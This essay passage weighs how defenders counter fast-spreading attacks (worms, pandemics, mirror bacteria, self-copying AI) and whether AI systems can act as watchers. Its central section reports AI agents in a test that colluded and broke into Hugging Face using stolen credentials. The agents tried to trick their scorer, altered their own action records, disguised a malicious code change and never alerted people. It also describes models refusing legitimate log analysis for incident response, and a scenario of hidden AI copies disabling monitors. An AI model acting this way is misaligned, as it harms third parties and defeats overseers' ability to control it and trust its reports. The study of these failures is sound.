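At its initial rate, the Slammer worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. It took longer mainly because its own traffic clogged the networks, and the defenders hardly slowed it. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards and relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

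Code Red infections had doubled about every 37 minutes. By the reasoning used for the outbreak, a hundred times as many administrators would have gained about four hours against it, but only 56 seconds against Slammer.

Staniford and colleagues had predicted such speeds the year before. They thought one type of worm could reach most or all vulnerable machines in "a few minutes to perhaps an hour", and an even faster type could do it in tens of seconds. Slammer falls within the first range. Three of Slammer's investigators had made the prediction themselves, but the measurements came from several independent networks, so this is no reason to doubt them.

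The Slammer worm carried no code designed to do damage, but it led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and it disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic, because no administrator could respond in time.

Defences can spread too, as patches do for software and vaccines do for people, which is a common reply to arguments about runaway growth. Microsoft had released a patch against Slammer about six months before the worm appeared, and a machine that had it was safe however fast the worm grew. But owners installed the patch at their own pace over months, and those who had not done so by that Saturday morning had no time left. A patch that installs itself overnight protects far more machines than one the owner must install, though a faulty automatic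 patch could break a great many machines at once.

### Bringing an outbreak below replacement

The majority can fight a pandemic by reducing transmission, which does not depend on removing cases one by one. Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if R is above one and shrinks with each generation of cases if R is below one. To bring R down to one, people have to prevent a share 1 − 1/R of the infections that would otherwise happen, which is 67% if R starts at 3 and 90% if it starts at 10.

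This works for an outbreak of any size. If R falls to 0.75, a million current cases lead to about 56,000 after ten rounds of infection, though a million would have overwhelmed the defenders who could remove 1,000 a day. Everyone who stays at home or wears a good mask helps a little, without needing to know who started the outbreak. A majority is therefore more useful here than it looks in the first model, provided that most people cooperate and can keep it up. A small minority that mixes freely may keep R above one within its own circle.

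Vaccines also lower R, but usually later. Esvelt says that scientists can design some types of vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. Testing, approval, manufacture and above all distribution take much longer. The United States and the G7 plan to have a vaccine within 100 days. Esvelt compares this with the omicron variant of the coronavirus, which had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half of those in Europe 100 days after it was first sequenced in South Africa in November 2021.

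Omicron spread unusually fast, and a slower pathogen would leave more time to make a vaccine. A vaccine that arrives after the first wave can still save many people in the next. But if cases of a new disease kept doubling every three days, it would reach everyone before day 100, and trials and manufacturing prevent researchers from delivering a vaccine much faster.

Finding an outbreak earlier gives every other response more time. If cases double every three days, finding it nine days sooner means facing an eighth as many. Esvelt proposes sequencing the genetic material in sewage at the busiest airports every day, without looking for any particular pathogen, so that even an unknown one could be detected. This would detect the attack without identifying the attacker, and it would help only if governments acted on an alarm while few people were visibly ill.

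### Protection installed in advance

Esvelt prefers defences that are already working when the first person falls ill. Buterin's filters are one example, but Esvelt explains in more detail how such protection might work. He divides it into active defences, which people have to put on or carry out, and passive ones, which prevent infections while people go about their lives.

The passive defences are mainly better ventilation and germicidal light. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the system is running, and Esvelt says they were considerably safer from the coronavirus than other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy. He is more hopeful about ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. He estimates that overhead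 lamps could remove more than 90% of the pathogens in the air and on surfaces within seconds.

Suppose R is 3 and lamps and ventilation prevent half of all infections. R falls to 1.5, so the epidemic is slower but still grows. If masks or changes in behaviour then prevent half of the remaining infections, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Neither measure would have been enough alone. The lamps also work from the first case, before anyone knows there has been an attack, and they work equally well against an accident or a natural disease.

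The main active defence is protective equipment for essential workers. Esvelt estimates that the people who provide food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing make up just over 10% of the American population. If they trust their equipment enough to go to work during a deadly pandemic, everyone else can stay at home and still have food. Esvelt calculates that someone in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and that even a filtered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six of them. He thinks that using germicidal light as well would protect against the rest.

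Esvelt is confident that early warning and good equipment together could make a country "virtually immune" to pandemic agents. When he wrote, however, suitable respirators still had to be developed, and an international commission had declined to relax its exposure limits for the lamps until there were more safety studies. Esvelt also co-founded organizations that work on biological defence, so he may be inclined to favour it. Still, his argument from incentives seems plausible. By the estimate he cites, common infections cost the American economy around $300 billion in 2017, so employers might pay for lamps that prevent colds and influenza even if nobody ever attacks.

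A majority helps here mostly as taxpayers, employers and builders. They don't need to find the attacker, and they can take years to install protections if they start soon enough. The protections also have to cover the routes by which the agent travels. Lamps in offices would do little against a disease that spread through soil, crops or wild animals.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, the hypothetical organisms discussed under Barak's post, may be an attack that defenders could not outnumber once it was released. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that such bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and lethally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.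 Some of the 38 signatories had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

Adamala and colleagues considered antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror-image versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. They thought these very unlikely to stop or reverse a global spread of mirror bacteria, mainly because nobody can treat every field, forest and ocean the way a hospital treats a patient. The bacteria would also keep evolving in the places that defenders had not reached. The researchers expected countermeasures to protect only a fraction of what was at risk. In the outbreak model, this means almost all the growth would occur where the defenders have no capacity.

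Others think the warning is too pessimistic. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that a Dr. Perrin criticized it for not discussing in more depth how the immune system might respond and the many drugs that could reduce the risk. If Perrin is right, infected people would have a better chance than Adamala and colleagues fear, but drugs would do little for wild plants.

A second objection comes from *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), in which Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled how mirror organisms would compete with existing ones. They judged it highly unlikely that mirror organisms would become widespread, because mirror organisms could use fewer of the nutrients in nature and established species would usually outcompete them.

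Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, replied that an invader has to reproduce faster than it dies, and that food affects only how fast it reproduces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, mostly because something eats or infects them. Mirror bacteria find less food and divide only 0.6 times a day. If they also die at a rate of 1 a day, they disappear. If predators leave them alone and they die at a rate of 0.3 a day, their population grows at a net rate of 0.3 a day and doubles in a little over two days.

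According to Agashe and colleagues, the models that rule out an invasion assume that mirror bacteria die as fast as other bacteria. In the same preprint's models with predators that attack only native bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade. Several of these critics had signed the original warning and so were defending their own work, but their objection rests on the preprint's own results and looks strong to that extent. It shows that an invasion is possible under some conditions. How common those conditions are depends on how much of the death rate in real soils and waters comes from predators and other causes that mirror bacteria would escape. Researchers can study this without building mirror bacteria.

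Mirror bacteria may thus be a case where r is close to zero, but the preparation would be exceptionally long and difficult. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away and would take large investments. In Think Global Health, two of the signatories give a range of 10 to 30 years. Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and that rules keep several hard, expensive and slow steps in the way of anyone who tries. Each step would give watchers time and something to look for. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Refusing to fund the work constrains only people who need the money, but a project this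 large would probably need a lot of it.

### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system that installed copies of itself on other people's computers would also be a self-propagating attack, and each copy could help make more. Lanchester's laws don't cover this case, because in them neither side gains fighters during the battle. Suppose a rogue system starts with a thousandth of the available computing power and repeatedly doubles its share by capturing other people's machines. After nine doublings, it has more than half. Barak's condition that rogue systems be completely dominated would hold at first, but it would fail by then unless the defenders had stopped the growth.

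Copying a large AI model takes much longer than copying a worm. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If that were the only delay, one copy could become 10,000 in about 30 hours. Smaller models and faster connections would shorten this, but having to find and break into each machine would lengthen it. People would probably have hours or days to respond instead of seconds.

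There are also far fewer suitable hosts. Many of the computers that can run a large model are in data centres, whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice when an expensive machine is busy with somebody else's work. They can then switch the machine off, an option that doesn't exist for an infected person. The idea of replacement also applies here. If a copy needs ten days to set up another and the defenders find each copy after five days on average, most copies disappear before making a successor, and the population dies out. The population grows if the defenders need a month instead.

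The most recent evaluations measure only part of this. AISI's simulated takeovers suggest that breaking into poorly defended machines may no longer be the main obstacle, but the models did not have to set up working copies of themselves and keep them running. The results therefore don't show how many lasting copies a system would make before someone shut it down, which determines whether the number of copies grows.

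Defenders could not expect to remove every copy of an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have downloaded it lawfully and any of them could restart it after a clean-up. They would have to keep each running copy from producing more than a fraction of a new copy on average, indefinitely, as with a disease that survives in wild animals. They could do part of that work before anyone detects a self-copying system, because repairs like those AISI's staff made to their own platform would slow its spread, just as repaired servers slowed Code Red when it returned.

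## Can a majority of AI systems do the watching?

People cannot read every log, message and order that might contain a trace of an attack. AI models can read far more of them, at any hour, and a company can double its number of AI watchers by running twice as many copies. In Karnofsky's scenario, the computing power that trained one advanced model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If 1% of those copies watched the rest, there would be several million full-time watchers. Anyone who compares the two sides by computing power, as Barak does, could reasonably hope that AI systems will make the defender majority much larger.

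AI systems could help in two roles. Some would be monitors that search for signs of an attack. Others would be bystanders that do ordinary work and report an attack if they come across one, as a neighbour or colleague might.

### What a million copies add

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they will mostly make the same mistakes when given the same evidence and instructions. If the model doesn't recognize a certain kind of attack, running a million copies won't help catch it.

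Copies may also share aims. Suppose training has given a model a goal that conflicts with its developer's wishes, and some copies begin to act on it. The copies assigned to watch them have the same goal, so they may notice what is happening and not report it. A million copies could therefore be useless for guarding against one another, even if they would be very useful against a human intruder.

Defenders could use models from several companies. How much a second model adds depends on how often it misses the attacks that got past the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second model misses 60% of the attacks that the first one missed, 6% get past both. If every further model also missed 60% of the remaining attacks, it would take six models to do as well as two independent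 ones. Only a few companies make leading models, and they train them by similar methods on much of the same text, so the models' mistakes probably overlap to some extent.

Copies of one model can still notice more than a single watcher if they look at different things. A copy that reads laboratory orders may detect something that a copy reading bank records cannot.

### Seven hundred agents join an attack

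In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well AI agents could break into software, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt, who took part in the discussion of Barak's essay, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report.

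OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked so that they could trick it. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

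Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents whether they agreed. One of them, apparently the same agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's systems, objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped the idea.

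No agent warned a person. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, and it found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. According to the model's analysis, these agents thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and none looked for a way. Another agent came across a private key and called for urgent containment, but it sent the call to the other agents.

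If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 0.25% chance of warning someone, independently of the others, the chance of at least one warning would have been 95%. Either the agents were less likely than that to warn someone or they were far from independent, and probably both.

The volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain this silence well, because it assumes that every witness wants somebody to report. These agents were trying to cheat on a test, and a warning would have ended the project they were working on. Adding more agents like them would not have made a warning much more likely.

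### How much this reveals about AI bystanders

The agents that made contact were not representative of AI systems, or even of the agents in the test. Many of them started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 were at most 6% of the agents launched, and most of the others probably never had to choose whether to join.

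About 95% of the participants were also copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. This makes the near-unanimity less surprising, since it is closer to one decision repeated several hundred times than to 700 separate decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol's small share doesn't show that it was more reluctant, because OpenAI may have launched fewer copies of it.

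Training may have contributed. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to sometimes collaborate with other agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The models were also running under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

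Nobody had assigned any of these agents to watch the others, so the incident is closer to a test of whether cheating pupils will report one another than to a test of exam supervisors. It is strong evidence that developers can't count on AI systems to report one another unprompted when they run on the same model and are in the same predicament. It is much weaker evidence about a model whose job is to watch, especially one from another company.

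It also bears on the question a commenter put to Karnofsky about how AI systems would come to trust one another enough to conspire. These agents hardly hesitated. Three hours after the first message on their main channel, 53 of them were using it, and more than four days passed before any began to verify who had sent a message. But the commenter was right that overseers could exploit such coordination. They could have read the messages, and a person posing as an agent could probably have joined in.

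The agents also made a serious mistake together. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tests, but they didn't simply submit the answers because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI did not use. The belief apparently spread from some agents that had read the same paper about the test. A thousand AI watchers could persuade one another to dismiss a real threat in the same way.

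They did correct some of their other mistakes. When one agent wrongly predicted their machines' next restart, others soon corrected it, because they could check the prediction against what had happened to their own machines. But hardly any of them had evidence about the scorer. Copies of a model seem better at correcting one another when they have seen different things, which is a reason to give AI monitors different sources of information as well as different makers.

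### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw related behaviour about six weeks before the attack. According to The Next Web, an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents communicating with one another, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI let the run continue. OpenAI took the affected service offline only after the service failed on 4 July, and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

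The preparation for the attack on Hugging Face itself was short. According to Wijk and colleagues' timeline, an agent began looking on the morning of 9 July for a way to access Hugging Face's private data. Another agent found working credentials about 26 hours later, and the first successful break-in came early on 11 July. That left at most about 45 hours to detect the preparation, unless someone had acted on the earlier alerts.

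Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its own systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI models that pick out the important security alerts. But *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells security services, adds that nobody judged the result critical enough to wake the response team in time. The attack took place over a weekend, and although AI models can keep watch at all hours, the people they report to are not always available. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

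The attack had weakened before Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, possibly for a reason unrelated to the defenders. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including the attack's leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

OpenAI recognized its own part in the attack last. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials.

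The response to warnings was therefore weaker than detection. OpenAI received at least two warnings before the attack, and Hugging Face's tools produced one during it, but each time people did too little or acted too late. More AI watchers would have helped only if they had made the warnings harder to ignore.

### AI models as investigators

Two groups then used AI models to work out what had happened, which tested the models as monitors instead of bystanders. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, and says AI agents let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

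The models Hugging Face tried first refused much of the work because of their safety rules. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The logs contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. So models from different companies do sometimes fail in different ways, and a defender with access to several can get around a failure. The episode also supports LeCun's claim that open release helps defenders, though Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on other models.

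Wijk and colleagues had less success with AI reviewers. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack, to read transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The reviewers made errors that nobody caught for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the reviewer failed to say clearly that this was deceptive.

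An early search for deception also missed that some agents had interfered with the records of their own actions. A later search, by the same model with more specific instructions, found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents had only run small tests, but monitors that depend on such records could miss a more determined effort. The second search suggests that some blind spots come from the instructions rather than the model. Defenders can correct those without another company's model if they think of the right thing to ask.

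Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the reviewing model had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no case of it. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. But no team of people could have read so much in six days, and the AI reviewers found most of what the investigators now know. Careful AI watching can be expensive, however. This review used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript.

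It is hard to tell how many of these failures came from asking a model to judge its own copies and a close relative. A model from another company might have been less sympathetic to the agents, or it might have made many of the same errors because the transcripts were so long and hard to follow. Running both models on the same transcripts would help separate the two explanations.

### Was this a step towards takeover?

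Six months before the Hugging Face incident, publicly known cases of AI systems cheating on tests mostly involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, thinks the incident was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover that begins with the takeover of an AI company. Her reasons are the number of agents, how readily they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how hard they worked to alter records.

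Cotra expects that leading models will probably be able, within about six months, to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside the company that made them. Those copies could then disable the systems meant to find them and recruit newer, more capable models, though her six-month estimate covers only the first step. If she is right, a company that monitors its AI systems with more of the same systems could lose its watchers one by one while still counting them as defenders.

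Others describe the incident in milder terms. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to the cloud service was only a simulation. One reader of Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue" was the right word, since a system trying very hard to finish its task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is grading it.

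The milder reading explains much of the behaviour, but not all. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and did so because the results might help the others. That goes beyond finishing one's own task, although several of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. An agent could also disable a monitor without malice, just because the monitor was preventing it from getting a good score.

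Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how many steps a takeover would require. The agents made little effort to hide from people, whereas a group that wanted to survive in secret would have to hide for months. Cotra is worried by how little they tried, because she thinks they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Nobody has tested that, and investigators who are looking for the agents may be much harder to deceive than a scorer.

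### Making AI systems report more

Developers could train AI systems to report wrongdoing, or at least tell them whom to contact. Either might have exposed the July attack earlier, since the agents discussed it openly. OpenAI plans to monitor more of its models' written reasoning. It also claims that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That is plausible for such a conspicuous attack, but checking guardrails against a known attack doesn't show how often they would flag harmless work.

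AI informants would make false reports too, partly because an agent often sees only a fragment of the situation. A second AI reviewer of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code thought the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. It pointed out that the agent had approval from the other agents and, as far as the agent knew, perhaps from the code's owner. Wijk and colleagues considered the behaviour plainly deceptive. If two copies of a model can disagree about a case this serious, they will probably disagree more often about ordinary work that looks odd.

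Since real attacks are rare, false reports could easily outnumber true ones, as in searches of whole populations. Waiting for several reports about the same case would help less than it does with independent human witnesses, because three copies of an AI system might misread the same log in the same way, and their three reports would then provide little more evidence than one.

The harm a false report does also depends on who receives it. A company's own security team can check the logs and dismiss a mistaken report in a few minutes. The police usually can't, and if a report like Claude's false murder tip got past their spam filter, they might arrest someone because of it. So it makes sense for AI systems to send most reports to people inside the company. But in Cotra's scenario, a rogue group of AI systems would try to take control of the company's internal monitoring, so the other AI systems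 would also need a way to report to people outside the company.

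## How reliable must the watch be, and what would that cost?

More reporting, by people or by AI systems, catches more attackers but also troubles more innocent people. How much reporting a society should have depends on how many attackers it can tolerate missing, which depends on how many people attempt attacks.

In the two-stage formula, one attempt succeeds with probability (1 − d)(1 − r), where d is the chance of interdiction and r the chance that resistance stops an attack once it has begun. If there are N independent attempts in a year, then

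yearly chance of catastrophe = 1 − [1 − (1 − d)(1 − r)]^N

When this is small, it is close to N(1 − d)(1 − r). Suppose there are 100 serious attempts a year, any one of which would be a catastrophe if it succeeded, and society tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If resistance stops half of the attacks that begin, watchers have to stop 99.98% of attempts before the attack begins. If resistance stops none, they have to stop 99.99%.

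| Serious attempts | Interdiction needed if resistance stops none | If it stops half | If it stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 90% | 80% | None needed |
| 1 a year | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 10 a year | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 100 a year | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 a year | 99.999% | 99.998% | 99.99% |

A 1% yearly chance is a lenient limit, since it compounds to 63% over a century. If there are 100 attempts a year and resistance stops half of those that interdiction misses, interdiction would have to work 99.9998% of the time to keep the risk at 1% for the whole century.

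For comparison, European authorities foiled 68% of the jihadist attacks that Europol counted between 2023 and 2025. If a society caught attackers at that rate and resistance stopped half of the rest, it could stay within the 1% limit only if serious attempts came no more than about once every 16 years. The police might do better against attacks that take longer to prepare, but they would have to do far better to reach 99.98%.

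It would also be hard to know whether a watch was that good. To be 95% confident that it missed fewer than one attacker in 5,000, the authorities would have to see it catch about 15,000 in a row. At 100 attackers a year, that would take 150 years. They could test it with people posing as plotters, but that would only cover disguises somebody has already thought of.

### Reducing the number of attempts

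Deterrence and restricted access both reduce N, the number of serious attempts a year. If resistance stops half of the attacks that aren't interdicted, cutting N from 100 to one lowers the required interdiction rate from 99.98% to 98%.

In the formula, halving the number of would-be attackers (N) turns a yearly risk of 1% into 0.5%, but only because the risk is already small. If 100 attempts each have a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 99.997% of the time, and with 50 attempts the figure is still 99.5%. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would reduce the risk from an easy weapon by only 5 or 10%. His estimate is consistent with the formula because it includes many cases where the risk is this high.

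Deterrence works only up to a point. Suppose 10,000 people would attack if they expected to get away with it, and near-certain arrest deters 9,900 of them. Even that extraordinary success would leave the 100 who belong to the apocalyptic residual, and harsher sentences would not deter them either. Bostrom also thinks that destructive acts are more likely once they are prominent in the culture. The first attack would make them prominent everywhere, so a single success could raise N for years.

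Restricted access can stop people whom punishment cannot. Bostrom expects it to help most in the first few years of a technology, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. If there are 10,000 of these specialists, and one person in a million belongs to the residual, there is only about a 1% chance that the group contains one. The true chance is higher because someone who wants the weapon has a reason to apply for the job, so Bostrom suggests screening applicants. He sees two gaps in present rules. Attackers can choose a country with laxer rules, and the rules mostly control samples of dangerous organisms, although knowledge and equipment increasingly matter more.

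One objection to watching everybody is that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe. Most terrorists want territory, power or recognition, which they can enjoy only if the world survives. Governments can sometimes bargain with them. Groups that want destruction for its own sake tend to be small and isolated. If they made one serious attempt per decade, and resistance stopped half of the attacks that went ahead, interdiction would need to stop only 80% of attempts. The police might manage that without watching the whole population.

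This objection is strong as long as weapons of mass destruction are hard to make, but it is weaker as a forecast because few people attempt what they know they can't do. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects scientific progress to give individuals and small groups ever more power to do harm, and expects AI systems far more capable than people to speed this up. If serious attempts began at one a year and doubled every two years, there would be 100 a year after about 13 years. Weapons that were easier to make would also attract people acting on a passing impulse, who would never have kept up five years of work as Aum Shinrikyo did.

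### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches what it might take to stop nearly everyone in such a world. In his "High-tech Panopticon", a "freedom tag" worn around each person's neck continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and people monitor the officers.

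He calculates that at about US$140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. For eight billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 illustrates what falling prices might make possible and is not an estimate of today's cost. He thinks the system could even save money at that price by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

The number of officers needed depends on how often the software raises a false alarm. If it raised one per wearer every 1,000 days, there would be eight million a day. At ten minutes each, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them. At one false alarm per wearer per day, it would take 170 million officers, and their wages alone would far exceed the budget.

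In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the software send an anonymous version of the recording to 100 random citizens, and that the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them find it worrying. If each citizen independently has a 20% chance of recognizing a real plot and a 3% chance of worrying about a harmless scene, the authorities would see 99.8% of the plots but only about one in a thousand harmless scenes. However, all 100 watch the same recording, so if a plot looks like cooking, nearly all of them will miss it.

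Past programmes of bulk collection found almost no plots that weren't already known, but they would be a poor guide to this system because it would monitor much more. If it had an independent 20% chance of recognizing each suspicious step, it would catch 99.98% of plots that take 39 such steps. To catch the same share of plots that take only five, it would need an 82% chance per step. The system might therefore be reliable enough against year-long projects and still fail against weapons that could be made at home, which are the strongest reason to build it.

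The cameras would also record what people type and read, so the authorities would not need to break any encryption. An attacker who planned with a downloaded AI model would lose the privacy that makes such models attractive. But a rogue AI system could not wear a tag, and the cameras would reveal it only if it needed people to do something in view.

Nearly every country would have to take part. Suppose that 99 of the 100 yearly attempts take place under a perfect watch, and one takes place in a country that has refused to take part and stops 68% of plots. If resistance stops half of the plots that country misses, that one attempt creates a 16% yearly risk, and attackers would have a strong reason to move there. Bostrom concludes that if a single use of a weapon could kill billions, even one state without adequate safeguards would be unacceptable. He therefore pairs preventive policing with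 a global authority strong enough to insist on it.

Bostrom gives no judgment on whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh the harms, though readers often think he recommends it. The paper's summary says that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", but that claim is conditional on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He says that he leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance because people already know them, not because they are weak, and that he chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose. He endorses only the narrower claim that the hypothesis gives us one real reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, and the weight of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

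### A hundred innocent people for each plotter

Bostrom also mentions locking people up whenever unreliable signs suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He expects that once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he doesn't say they would be right to.

In fact, the ratio assumes a remarkably accurate test. If there are 100 plotters among eight billion people, the odds that a given person is one start at one to 80 million. To reach one to 100, the evidence has to multiply them by 800,000. The test in the earlier example, which flags 99% of attackers and 0.1% of innocent people, multiplies them by 990. Two such tests, if independent, are enough to reach the ratio, but what they achieve depends on how the authorities combine them:

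| Whom the authorities stop | Attackers caught | Innocent people stopped | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails the first test | 99% | 8 million | 39% |
| Only those who fail both | 98% | 8,000 | 63% |
| Anyone who fails either | 99.99% | 16 million | 0.5% |

(The last column assumes 100 attempts a year and resistance that stops half of those that begin.)

No way of combining these two tests both keeps the risk low and stops few innocent people. If only people who fail both tests are stopped, fewer than a hundred innocent people are stopped for each plotter, but two attackers a year are missed, which is far too many. Stopping everyone who fails either test keeps the risk below 1%, but 160,000 innocent people are then stopped for each plotter.

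The harm to innocent people depends on what "stopping" someone means. Jailing 16 million innocent people would be monstrous. Bostrom mentions milder versions, such as barring people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment, or making only people on a list wear the tag. A list of 16 million is 0.2% of humanity, so the other 99.8% would be free of the cameras. But the list would work only if the tests identified 99.99% of future attackers, including those who have not yet decided to attack.

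### When the watcher becomes the danger

Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use universal surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it to enforce its views, and that people might stop saying anything unusual. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress".

A society that tolerates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has to include the chance that a tyrant seizes the watch. Even if the watch stopped every outside attacker, a 1% yearly chance of such a takeover would reach that limit by itself, and over 50 years the chance would be about 40%. Civilization might recover from the smaller disasters in Bostrom's range, but people under constant watch would find it very hard to remove the person who controlled it.

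He replies that a society without such a system may end up with one anyway. After a first attack, a frightened government might hurriedly build something much worse, so starting a careful project in calm times could make tyranny less likely. The system would also take years to build, and there might be only days of warning. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who gained control of the system could switch it on.

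Insiders are a problem even without a tyrant. If the system assigns recordings at random, one corrupt officer among 170,000 will rarely see the plot they want to hide. But someone who controls the software can hide a whole group from every officer. If the software were an AI system with aims of its own, it would be a rogue actor that could see into almost every room and send armed police. The defender majority would then have nowhere to prepare resistance without being watched.

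Surveillance could also create attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance produces more people like her, who then seem to justify more surveillance.

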